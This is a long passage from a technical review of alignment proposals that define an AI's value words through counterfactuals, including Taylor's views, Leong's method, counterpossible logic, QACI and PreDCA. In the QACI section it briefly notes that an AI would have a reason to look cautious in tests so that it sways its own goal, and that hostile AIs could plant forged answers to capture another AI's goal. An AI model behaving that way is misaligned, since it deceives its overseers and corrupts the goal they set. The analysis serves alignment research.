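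Demski also considers giving counterfactuals their own prices without refunds. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent takes only the closed box and gets $10. Some traders then say that taking both would have brought $11, because they think the contents were already fixed, while others say $1, because they think the prediction would have changed. The agent never takes both boxes in that round, so the first group can keep the price at $11 indefinitely. An AI that never falls silent could likewise keep a false belief about how people would have talked if it had.

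Recent work has not removed this difficulty. In the embedded equilibrium of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent that considers an action it certainly won't take infers that it must be in a different universe, much as the agent at the bridge infers that arithmetic is inconsistent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. The paper builds on Armstrong's observation that agents avoid this obstacle if they reason with probabilities. But the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge shows that an agent can reason with probabilities and still lack sensible beliefs about actions it won't take.

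### Which repairs fix a meaning

Search orders and modal fixed points protect only the agent's choices, because they allow it to hold false beliefs about actions it doesn't take as long as it still chooses well. The chicken rule can also fix the meaning of a value word, but only if people would talk the same way no matter what had silenced the AI. Conditional probabilities taken as basic could fix that meaning for an AI that is sometimes really silent, if someone works out how to construct them.

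Replacing the AI's output gives a value word a definite meaning even if the AI always acts, provided the designer has specified which copies and forecasts change with it. This method doesn't determine which specification is right. Yudkowsky and Soares hope agents won't need a general theory of impossible suppositions, because agents only have to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. A counterfactual anchor also depends on a narrow question, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that it is always meaningful to ask what would happen if a deterministic program returned something else.

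## A robot that reads its own source code: is there a fact to anchor to?

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares that doubt and explains it with an example. Suppose you study physics and discover that you are a robot running source code A. You believe you can take either action X or action Y, and you take X. Later you run A on the observations you had at the time, and it returns X. You still want to say you could have taken Y. But if you had taken Y after the same observations, A would have returned Y, and the output of A on that input is a fixed mathematical fact.

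Taylor complains that nobody has given a good account of logical counterfactuals, and she sees a reason why nobody could, since anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough reaches a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues also avoid logical counterfactuals, but their description of them as "not yet mathematically well-defined" is more hopeful than Taylor's view.

One reader objected that every counterfactual conflicts with what happened, and that people cope by keeping the supposition apart from their other beliefs. If we suppose that a broken vase had not broken, we set aside our knowledge that it broke, and what remains is consistent. Taylor replied that the robot's case differs because the supposition itself contains the conflict. Anyone who supposes that A returned Y can still derive from the code that it returned X, without having seen what the robot did.

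Taylor offers two alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism and policy-dependent source code. She developed both for agents that choose actions, but they also matter for an AI whose value words depend on what people would have meant if it had stayed silent.

### If there is no fact about what would have happened

According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently, only the actions you take and the observations you get. Before you act, you don't know what you will do, so you can work out what must follow from each action and choose accordingly. But once you know that you took X, every statement that begins "if I took Y" is trivially true.

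Suppose an AI does not know in the morning what it will do. It has proved that if it is silent, people use "harm" for bodily injury, and it has no proof of any other meaning. By noon it has proved that it will send a message. Since a false condition implies anything, it can now also prove that if it is silent, people use "harm" for any disappointment. The AI has lost its anchor, although nobody has changed how they use the word.

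An agent that only has to choose can accept this, because it needs the conditionals only until it chooses. But a goal has to last while the AI carries out its plan, and people have to be able to check the AI's behaviour against it. Taylor acknowledges that agents with different knowledge will disagree about the conditionals, which makes it hard for one to judge another's choice. An auditor with a faster computer might know in advance what the AI will do. For the auditor, every meaning of "harm" is then equally anchored, so there is no way to say whether the AI has kept to its goal. One reader suggested that the agent that knows more is more right, but that makes the problem worse, because the best-informed agent has no anchor left.

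Demski thinks that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals, but probabilities conditional on the AI not acting are undefined once the AI is certain that it will act. Demski's test for a real counterfactual is whether it can be true or false independently of whether its condition holds. An anchor has to pass this test, because what people would have meant had the AI been silent must be a definite fact even when the AI speaks. A nonrealist designer therefore can't use a counterfactual anchor. The designer could instead record what the AI expected before it worked out its action, and define "harm" by that record. Everyone could consult the record, but it would contain the AI's early guesses about people, and later evidence could not correct them.

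### If a silent AI would have had different code

People's choices raise a similar problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a citizen who votes for one candidate seems to have made a choice only if they could have voted for another had they wanted to, even if earlier events had already settled the vote. In that hypothetical case, the citizen's wants are different as well as their vote. Taylor's other alternative, *policy-dependent source code*, also changes both the agent and the action.

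The same program can't follow two different policies. If you had taken Y after reading that your code was A, your policy would have been different, so you would have been running some other program, B, and would not have read that your code was A. Taylor traces the puzzle to the assumption that what you see depends only on your earlier actions. On her view, the code you read depends on your whole policy, including what you would do after reading it.

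This removes the contradiction, because B does return Y. It also makes spurious proofs harmless. An AI running A may prove that A is not silent, but if it believes a silent AI would have had different code, that proof has no bearing on what people would mean after silence. Taylor concludes that such an agent does not need the chicken rule.

But Taylor accepts that if you had found you were running B, you should expect to learn that the programmers wrote it and that something earlier was different too. Eventually the difference must come from something like a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws of physics. Suppose an AI passes on medical records because its builders saw nothing wrong with it. A silent program might have come from builders who had just lost a privacy lawsuit, in a country where patients often sue. "Consent" would then mean what people in that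 country mean by it. Taylor expects her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, and it can give the evidential figure, 0.14, in the earlier consent example.

The answer depends on which program B is, and Taylor agrees that this is undetermined. One reader proposed A′, a copy of A with a built-in instruction to be silent, which Taylor regards as the version of her view that changes the code least. But somebody must have added that instruction, and who added it and why would be part of the world the anchor refers to.

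Demski objects that the worlds where the agent had different code may be very different from ours. Suppose an agent often chooses between a left path, which always yields 10, and a right path, which yields 5. It has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite that experience. The most likely universe containing such a program may be one where this choice almost never arises and the right path usually yields 100. The agent would then go right and get 5.

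Demski also sketches, with rough numbers, how this could prevent an agent from ever learning. For each number N, imagine a program that normally goes left, but after N turns goes right whenever it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose that one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs has far greater rewards than the real world. By about N = 10, one of the programs is probably in a very rich world, and the agent prefers to act as that program does. Whenever the agent has gone right less than about a tenth of the time, going right looks attractive again. Demski admits that this reasoning is loose.

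Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger assumption. If an agent that seems to maximise some score goes right, either going right gets the highest score, or the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual keeps the code fixed, so we have to suppose that going right gets the highest score, even though going left is obviously better. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail.

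Taylor may well be right about which supposition is stranger, but an anchor needs a consistent world whose people are enough like us for their usage to count as ours. Taylor also grants that the more out-of-character decisions an agent makes, the stronger the evidence that an unusual process produced that agent. An AI built to answer questions would make thousands of such decisions during a year of silence. The most likely builders of an AI that stayed silent that long are people who wanted a machine that never answers, and their neighbours' use of "harm" may have little in common with ours.

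### Forgetting what the program returns

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong suggests changing what the agent knows. Leong distinguishes *raw counterfactuals*, which are consistent alternative models of the world, from *decision counterfactuals*, which change only the choice. In a decision counterfactual about the prisoner's dilemma, you are the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when you "magically cooperate". This usually approximates a raw counterfactual well enough, but it fails when something earlier, such as a prediction, depended on what kind of person you were.

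For an agent that knows enough about itself and its world, the only raw counterfactual is what will really happen. Leong's solution is to erase some of that knowledge until several consistent cases remain. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in one only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other when you see the million. If you see the million, you know that you will take only that box. But if you erase your knowledge of both what you see and what you will do, two cases remain. Some agents see the million and take only that, and they do better than those who see an empty box and take the $1,000.

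In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it is trying to get the most money and remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is consistent, so the agent can compare them without relying on a false proof. Leong adds that if erasing information never leaves several consistent cases, there is no decision problem.

To find an anchor this way, an AI would forget that it acts, then look at how people talk in the cases where it is silent. The answer depends on what else it forgets. In the consent example, the public's forecast reveals the action, so the AI has to forget the forecast too. Forgetting the action also removes its only evidence that its builders were bold, so the result is the evidential figure again. If the AI had read about the builders' boldness in a company history, it could keep that knowledge, and the chance of loose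 usage would be 0.50.

Two AIs with the same code and the same public could therefore give "consent" different meanings because only one of them had read the company history. Leong accepts this kind of relativity for decisions. In one example, two people will both choose option A. If one of them learns that the other will choose A, they treat that choice as fixed. If they instead learn that the other will make the same choice as they do, which is also true, they treat it as depending on their own.

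A related view is that the question is about a simplified model, not the real world. An agent that knows its code won't return Y can still consider a model that treats the code, its output and the action as a single thing and ignores any conflict between them. People seem to reason in roughly this way, so an AI that is good at building models might do the same without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

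A coarse model of society could well give a definite answer about how people would use "harm" without the AI. But a more capable AI would normally use a more detailed model, and the answer might change once the model included, say, journalists who had read the code. To keep the meaning stable, the designer would have to fix the model's level of detail, much as Holtman's designers write a planning world by hand.

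### If the supposition is impossible

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard theory, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. An impossible "if" part holds in no possible world, so the theory makes every counterpossible true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* quotes Lewis accepting this result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

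This view, *vacuism*, anchors a value word to every meaning at once, as the ordinary "if" of classical logic does. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that any probability could appear valid if a supposition contradicts what an AI has learned from its training data.

Yet some counterpossibles seem plainly false. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle is impossible, but if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America surely would not have cared, so the claim that they would have sounds false.

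Williamson replies in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that such intuitions come from a normally reliable rule of thumb. We suppose the "if" part and judge whether the "then" part fits. Once we accept that the children would not have cared, we reject the claim that they would have, although on his view both claims are true because the supposition is impossible.

Suppose somebody is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. Williamson also argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would have been right, though this seems false. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. The number of right answers was 0, so it would have been 1. Assuming a false output for A could likewise lead, through arithmetic, to any meaning of "harm" at all.

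Berto and colleagues reply that we need not keep all of arithmetic under the supposition. To judge that the answer would still have been wrong, we only have to keep the question, the answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. What else we keep depends on context, and in a proof by contradiction mathematicians keep the rest of arithmetic. This is a good response to Williamson, but it helps the designer of an anchor no more than McNamara's similar appeal to context does.

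Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, shows how vacuism follows from Williamson's definition of a necessary truth as one that would hold whatever were the case. A necessarily does not return "none", so if it returned "none", it would not return "none". But trivially, if A returned "none", it would return "none". A's returning "none" would therefore have contradictory consequences, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

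We can block the argument by denying that whatever follows logically from a supposition's consequences is also one of its consequences. Torza also offers a solution, compatible with vacuism, in which people reject conflicting statements under consistent suppositions but may accept them under inconsistent ones. That may describe how people reason, but it would leave an AI free to accept two conflicting meanings of "harm".

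Kocurek describes a compromise on which counterpossibles are informative only when they concern evidence. A detective narrows the suspects to Jones and Smith, brings both in, and learns that Smith was abroad. She can still explain why she brought Smith in by saying, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." She means that her evidence pointed to one of the two, not that Smith would have committed the crime if Jones hadn't. On this view, we could learn what to infer from the AI's silence by supposing that A returned "none", but an anchor depends on what the silence would have led to.

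### What a ranking of impossible worlds would have to settle

Nolan, Berto and others allow counterpossibles to be false by adding *impossible worlds* and looking at the closest ones. Most philosophers who use these worlds treat them as abstract descriptions, such as sets of sentences, so they needn't believe that contradictions really exist. But in one of these descriptions, people might use "harm" only for bodily injury and also for any disappointment. The meaning of the AI's value words therefore depends on which impossible worlds are closest.

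The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) calls the problem of ordering such worlds by closeness to ours "quite open". A world where every sentence is true is clearly further from ours than one that differs only in that a man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over. It is much harder to say which worlds are closest to ours among those where a program returns an output it doesn't actually return.

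*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) sorts worlds into layers. Possible worlds come first, followed by worlds that violate a necessary truth about what things are but still obey classical logic, and then by worlds where logic can fail. For example, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it had atomic number 50 and still reason logically that it would be a metal.

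It is harder to decide which layer a false program output belongs in. The code and the axioms of arithmetic together rule out A returning "none", so we can keep classical logic only by giving up some of those axioms. If we keep the axioms, we are in the outermost layer, where each sentence can be true or false regardless of the others. Huang and Wen require only that the supposition be true in the relevant worlds of that layer and, in the stronger of their two systems, that there be at least one such world, which leaves open which worlds are relevant.

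Nolan also discusses the *Strangeness of Impossibility Condition*, which counts every possible world as closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Under this condition, when we suppose that the AI sent nothing, we imagine a power cut or a hardware fault, because those are possible.

An example from the philosopher David Vander Laan, which Kocurek repeats, counts against the rule. A student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim "If the program printed 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. Yet a malfunctioning computer could print the word even if arithmetic were consistent. We seem to assume that the computer is working properly, even though this means considering an impossible world.

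An anchor would need a ranking that does the same and also places worlds where a working AI returns "none" closer than worlds where its hardware has failed. Under that ranking, the false output would have to change every copy of the program and every forecast based on a copy, but leave the rest of arithmetic alone, so that banks' computers still added correctly. People would also have to use "harm" the same way in all the closest worlds, or the word would have no single meaning.

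Computer scientists already do something similar. Kocurek describes Jenny's argument that they study what would be computable if certain unsolvable problems were solvable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. But if one could, another program could determine which formulas of first-order logic are valid. Computer scientists usually make this precise by imagining a machine with an extra device that supplies the missing answers, and such a machine involves no contradiction.

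A designer could treat the AI in a similar way. To rank the impossible worlds, the designer would have to identify every place where A's output makes a difference. But the designer could then replace A with a silent program in each of those places. The resulting world would be consistent, so the anchor would no longer need impossible ones.

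## QACI: changing a stored question instead of the AI's action

A designer can avoid tracking down every copy and forecast of the AI's program by supposing that something other than the program had been different. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Tamsin Leake, who founded the non-profit alignment organisation Orthogonal, and Julia Persson suggest changing the contents of a file. They call their scheme QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval".

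The interval takes place before anyone launches the AI. A computer fills a large file with random data, and a person opens it. According to Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, the person does not answer if the file looks random. If it contains a readable question, the person thinks about it for perhaps a week, then writes an answer in a second file. The real file is random, so the real person may never answer anything. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have written if the file had contained a particular question.

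Leake and Persson's opening question is how to score actions well. The answer has to be a mathematical expression that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for an action that scores well. The expression can refer to the person's answer to another question, so the person can pass notes to a counterfactual version of themselves who has a fresh week to think. They can repeat this as often as they need. Leake considers this a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

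### Finding and replacing a file

In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake (writing as carado, 2023) argues that a goal should consist only of mathematics, because an AI may reinterpret human concepts as it learns. The definition therefore can't mention a laptop or a person. It has to pick out the file from all the universes that a computer could simulate.

Each universe starts in a state α, which also determines its laws. Leake and Persson treat α as the input to a universal quantum computer, so at least one α produces our physics. They give a weight to each α and, for any later state ω, to the states that could follow it. The weights of these following states fall with the square of the number of computing steps from ω.

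Let q be the real question file, with a length of n bits. To find it, Leake and Persson consider pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a world into the file and everything else, which they call τ. Program g puts a world back together with a different file, q′, of the same length:

$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau), \qquad g(q', \tau) = \omega'.$$

The new world ω′ is the counterfactual one. When f splits it, f must also return the new file q′ and the same τ, so f(g(q′, τ)) = (q′, τ) for every possible n-bit file q′.

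Many pairs pass this test, so each gets a weight. In simplified notation, it is

$$K(f,g)\;\cdot\;\delta(\omega)\;\cdot\;\operatorname*{average}_{q'}\;\frac{S(\omega, \omega')}{T_f + T_g}.$$

K(f, g) is larger for simpler programs, and it counts only once any information that the two programs share. δ(ω) is the weight of the state in which f finds the file. S(ω, ω′) measures how much of their past the two worlds share, and T_f and T_g are the numbers of steps the programs take. The average is over all n-bit files.

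To find the answer to a question q′, we put q′ into the world and search that world's futures for an answer file in the same way. The weight of each possible answer depends on how easy it is to find.

### Asking what "harm" means

To apply this to a value word, suppose q′ asks for a program that sorts events into harm and not harm. Suppose also that the random generator keeps a copy of the file in memory to check that the disk saved it correctly. In this example, three pairs of programs pass Leake and Persson's test.

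With the first pair, τ contains the copy in memory, and g changes only the file on disk. The generator's check then fails. The person suspects that a hacker planted the question and cautiously defines harm as bodily injury.

With the second pair, τ records only that the copy matches the file, so g changes both. The check succeeds, and the person's definition includes distress as well as injury.

The third pair is stranger. Let b be the first bit of the file, and let w be 0 if the person uses "harm" narrowly and 1 if they use it for any disappointment. In place of w, τ contains a bit that is 0 when w equals b and 1 when it doesn't. To keep τ the same, g must change how the person uses "harm" whenever it changes the file's first bit. This pair also passes the test, since f returns the new file and the same τ.

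Suppose the weights are as follows, measured relative to the best case in each column:

| What g changes besides the file | Simplicity | Shared past | Speed | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 44% |
| The copy in memory | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 55% |
| Sometimes the person's usage | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.003 | 1% |

The second pair does best on shared past because a different random draw would have changed both copies, while only a fault could have changed the disk alone. Leake and Persson would average the scores from all the answers, so an action that causes distress without injury would count as harm with a weight of about 56 per cent.

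But that figure depends on the programming language we use to measure simplicity. In the version of K that Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit of program length divides the weight by four. If the second pair took one more bit to write in another language, its share would fall to 23 per cent, and distress would count as harm with a weight of only about 26 per cent, even though the person and the file were the same. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that details of how Turing machines are encoded could dominate the result. Leake also concedes that the definition leaves the two programs "a lot of degrees of freedom", "perhaps too much".

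Averaging over all files causes another problem, because almost all of them are noise. Suppose a pair of programs changes the person's usage only when the file begins with "What". About one random file in four billion begins with those four letters, so this pair has almost the same average shared past as one that never changes the person's usage. It is therefore penalized for little except the extra length of its programs, even though it mishandles exactly the kind of file the designer wants to insert.

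### What the move to a file gains

The file in QACI really could have been different, so QACI doesn't require supposing that the AI's program returns something it does not return. *QACI*, a post about locating files, suggests that if the file is quantum-random, inserting a question might just mean finding the branch of the universe where the generator produced that question. Intervening on the draw would then give the same answer as conditioning on its result, as with random erasure.

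The AI's own action can't start a five-and-ten loop either, because acting can't change what a file contained before launch.

This would not be enough if the definition were an ordinary "if" statement. An AI that knows the file was random could prove "if the file contained this question, the answer was m" for every m, because the condition is false. QACI avoids this by constructing a second world and working out what follows there. It treats the answer as a function of the question, much as M(none) treated usage as a function of the AI's action. The functions f and g create the gap where the question goes.

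A file may also be easier to define than a default policy. A member of the project argues, in the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, that it is easier to point to a statistically unique piece of data than to a physical thing such as a diamond, because the definition depends less on the AI's theory of physics. The member also acknowledges a drawback, that the person who answers gets the power to decide.

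This is a considerable drawback for a value word, because QACI replaces how people in general would use "harm" with what one person would write. Burge's patient, for example, would have written down his mistake about arthritis. But a careful person could spend the week consulting doctors and dictionaries, or ask for a longer process that involves more people. Leake makes a similar point about lock-in, arguing that a reasonable person would ask for a future in which people can reflect and change their minds, rather than ask the AI to make everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023.

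### Answers in the wrong place

A short answer such as "yes" occurs all over any universe, so a search for it would find countless copies that nobody wrote in reply to the question. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature, which makes each answer hard to produce by accident:

$$\text{Sign}(r, q') = \text{Hash}(r \,\|\, q') \,\|\, r.$$

The symbol ‖ joins two strings of bits, r is the answer, and Hash turns its input into a string of about two billion bits. Because the question is part of the input, an answer to one question does not have the right signature for another. Leake and Persson require a hash that the AI can't compute by any trick but that people can feasibly compute outside the AI. It must also take longer to compute than f and g have time for, so that these programs must find an existing signed answer instead of generating one. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that needs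 a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary computers, but they do not supply a specific function.

Signatures don't stop deliberate forgery. Leake separates "naive" mislocations, in which the search finds a meaningless match, from "adversarial" ones, in which somebody plants a match. Leake hopes correct answers will outweigh naive mislocations when the AI averages the scores. But a later AI, or a distant alien civilisation, could fill its part of the universe with forged answers that serve its own goals.

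QACI defends against this by favouring earlier states. For each pair of programs, the search uses only the states with the greatest weight, which should be the earliest ones where the pair works. A forger can still make a copy that a simpler pair would find. If the forgery appears after a thousand times as many steps as the real answer, the delay reduces its weight to about a millionth of the real answer's. But if the programs that find it are ten bits shorter, their simplicity raises its weight by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which cancels the reduction.

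Leake and Persson also place the question between two large records of the world, which could contain Wikipedia, the AI's code and a language model. Their formula requires the question to come before the second record, which people make before launching the AI, but it doesn't require this of the answer. *QACI* had said that the question, the answer and the AI should come in that order. If the person fails to answer in time, the search for an answer can continue past the launch, when the AI could have written the answer itself. Requiring the answer to come before the second record seems easy, but it would mean locating that record, or the AI's launch, in the counterfactual world too.

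Leake's later post *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* treats the simplicity prior as a central difficulty. Such a prior gives weight to every universe that a short program can produce, including universes whose inhabitants try to influence anyone who relies on it. A commenter on QACI proposed limiting the damage by drawing one hypothesis at random instead of averaging them. If hostile agents controlled 5 per cent of the weight, they would have some influence on every averaged score. With a single draw, they would have a 5 per cent chance of controlling the AI's goal completely and would otherwise have no influence.

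### What the person expects of the AI

Like cutting at the power switch, changing the file leaves the person's beliefs about the AI unchanged. These beliefs matter more here because the person knows the plan. A random generator would practically never produce a readable question, so anyone who reads one can infer that they are in a counterfactual and that their answer may determine an AI's goal. One of Leake's characters worries that this discovery would drive the person mad. Another replies that it makes sense to cooperate, since the answer can still affect the real world.

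Even a calm person would answer differently than in ordinary conversation, because they would be writing instructions for a powerful machine. They might define "harm" as a lawyer would, trying to close every loophole. That could make the instructions better, but it would make them weaker evidence of what people mean by the word.

The AI's program can also affect the answer before the AI runs. If the person tests the code during the week and finds that it exploits any gap in a definition, they will probably define "harm" more broadly than if the code had seemed cautious. A functional AI would then have a reason to be a program that looks cautious in tests. The designer would again have to decide which copies and forecasts of the program to change.

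### Criticism and later work

In one discussion of QACI, a reader asked how it deals with counterfactuals being underdefined. Leake answered that its counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be underdefined. Leake is right once someone has fixed the physics, the simplicity measure and the other ingredients, because the formula then gives a definite result. But the reader's worry still applies to the choice of those ingredients. The reader suggested that the AI should stay uncertain about which counterfactuals are right and consider how people would want it to reason, while Leake thought accuracy would be enough.

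Another objection is that although the AI's action no longer creates a loop, the person's answer can, because it may refer to QACI. They could answer every question with "one minus whatever QACI returns for this question". Only ½ equals one minus itself, and they could instead answer "yes if QACI returns no, and no otherwise", which has no solution. The commenter who raised this problem connected it with Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define its own truth. The usual remedy is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only those below it, but the designer would then have a different version of QACI at each level.

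Ordinary accidents matter too if the process runs for millions of counterfactual weeks. A truck might hit the person, or they might spill coffee on the keyboard and submit nonsense. Leake proposes asking many counterfactual versions of the person and letting later ones ignore garbled answers. This doesn't help much if somebody launches a hostile AI during the week, because the AI could corrupt all the answers. Leake lists that case as an open problem.

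Readers also objected that QACI seems to need an extremely capable AI to be useful, since nobody can compute the formula directly. Leake replies that an AI can make good guesses about quantities it can't compute, just as people can guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe from its beginning. The project member in the theory-of-change discussion adds that scoring actions instead of whole worlds should let weaker systems contribute, for example by writing advice that people can read.

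Public work on the mathematics appears to have slowed. As of April 2026, the LessWrong profile of carado listed three posts newer than the formal version, and none was a new version of QACI. On Orthogonal's donation page, Leake still calls QACI the organisation's "foremost agenda", but the text repeats the founding announcement. Leake has mentioned a possible "QACI 2", which would find the person by looking for whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI, instead of using a special file.

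## PreDCA: anchoring to programs that ran before the AI

In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, proposed PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), in which an AI finds the agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out what they want, and helps them get it. Like QACI, PreDCA relies on people as they were before the AI's launch, but it infers their goals from the programs their brains were running instead of from their answers to a question. Its counterfactual also changes those people's behaviour instead of the AI's.

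PreDCA is based on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. The theory formally defines what it means to suppose that a program returns something other than what it actually returns.

### Beliefs about programs and physics together

A Bayesian agent gives every event a probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the one that gives it the worst expected outcome. This lets the agent leave a question completely open, without treating the answers as equally likely. Decision theorists call this *Knightian uncertainty*.

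Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes hypotheses about both the physical state of the universe, which may be its whole history, and a table that gives an output for every program on a finite list. Most of these tables contain mistakes. For example, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) considers tables in which 7 × 9 is 63, 16 or 42. A hypothesis connects the tables to physics. Under one hypothesis, for instance, a calculator displays whatever the table gives for 7 × 9.

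The *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the physical world runs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy informally explains that a program is running if the physical world would look different were the program's output different. By this test, a calculator can run 7 × 9, and so can a person multiplying in their head or even 63 coins arranged in seven rows of nine.

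Formally, the transform adds to each physical history the set of tables that the history does not rule out. A program is running if all the tables in that set agree on its output. Suppose there is only one program, which returns 0 or 1, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions over physical states that go with each output. The probability that the program is not running is then at most

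$$1 - d_{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any event.

In the earlier consent example, people use the word loosely with probability 0.86 if the AI's program returns "act" and 0.46 if it returns "none". If the physical description recorded only how people talk, the distance between the two distributions would be 0.40, so the program would be running with a probability of at least 0.40. If the description also includes the public's forecast, which is always correct, the distributions do not overlap and the program is certainly running. It is running even if nobody launches the AI, because the public has run its code.

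### Supposing a different output

To suppose that A(h) is "none", the agent keeps only the part of its hypothesis in which the table gives "none" for A(h). This creates no contradiction, because the hypothesis describes a physical world for each possible output without specifying what A(h) is.

In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says that this works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour. If a hypothesis were certain that A(h) is "send the message", supposing that A(h) is "none" would leave no possibilities, which the theory scores as the best outcome. The agent would then choose to stay silent, refuting the hypothesis. This resembles the chicken rule. Scoring an empty supposition this way may help an agent choose, but it can't define "harm", because the supposition contains no people who use the word.

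The agent also chooses its whole policy in advance, using its original hypotheses. Unlike Taylor's nonrealist, it therefore keeps its counterfactuals even after it has worked out what it will do.

But the theory builds what would follow from a false output into the hypotheses instead of deriving it. Suppose that under one hypothesis the public's forecast matches whatever A returns, and under another the forecast is "action" whatever A returns. Since A does act, both predict the same forecast, but the first gives the logical figure for loose usage, 0.46, and the second gives the causal figure, 0.86.

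Kosoy expects the agent to start with a preference for simple hypotheses and narrow them down with evidence. That should work well for ordinary computers, because "the screen shows whatever the program returns" is shorter than a list of everything the screen has shown, and it implies what the screen would have shown if the output had been different. It is less clear what the agent should conclude if the forecast came from an engineer's summary of the code. So the AI still has to learn or assume the graph that functional decision theory takes as input.

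Kosoy and Appel also restrict which outputs the agent may suppose. The agent's policy determines what its program returns only on histories the agent has actually experienced, because otherwise it could never trust its memory. If the public tested the AI with invented memories, supposing that the AI is silent would not determine the result of the test. The AI would then assume whichever result was worse for its goals. This rule is workable for making choices, but under it the chance of loose usage could be anything from 0.46 to 0.86.

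### Who could have prevented the AI

Let G be the AI's program and H another agent. Kosoy calls H a *precursor* of G if some policy, had H followed it, would have prevented G's code from running. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives three examples: the person who pressed the button to start the AI, their cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago.

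The supposition is now about H's policy, but the theory treats people as programs too. The AI also knows something about what they did, since it would not be running if somebody had stopped it. Kosoy acknowledges that if a hypothesis already implies that H creates G, supposing that H does otherwise again leaves no possibilities. She suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether H creates G, as long as they are not much more complicated to describe. As with Leong's method, the answer may depend on what the AI erases.

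Still, PreDCA needs much less from its counterfactual than the original anchor does. It uses the counterfactual only to determine whether G's code would run, not how people would have talked, because once the AI has found its precursors, it studies them as they actually were.

Even deciding whether someone is a precursor is complicated. If the public has already tested the code, an engineer who leaves the switch off does not prevent the code from running, so she is a precursor only if she could also have prevented the test.

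### Reading a goal from a program

The AI next has to decide which programs are agents and what they want. Kosoy and Appel measure how well an agent pursues a goal by comparing it with random policies. For a *utility function* U, which scores outcomes by how good they are, the measure is

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr\big[\text{a random policy does at least as well as } H \text{ by } U\big].$$

Any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. PreDCA therefore takes a program's score under a utility function U and subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. A program counts as an agent if its score is still high for some U, and that U is probably its goal.

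Soto gives the example of Alice, who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. Suppose that each time she can choose from 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, four of them red. A random policy would pick four red things one time in 256, so the goal "pick red things" gets 8 bits. If describing that goal takes 3 bits, its final score is 8 − 3 = 5. A random policy would match Alice's exact sequence one time in 65,536, so the goal "pick this exact sequence" gets 16 bits, but describing it also takes 16 bits, which leaves a final score of 0. The AI concludes that Alice likes red things because that goal has the higher score.

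Even an ideal agent's behaviour may not fully determine its goal. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be nearly equivalent, but agreed after a reader questioned it that this was false as stated. An agent's best policy may stay the same if we change how much it values everything that follows an action it never takes. The penalty for complexity should rule out many such changes, but people's goals for situations they would always avoid may remain uncertain.

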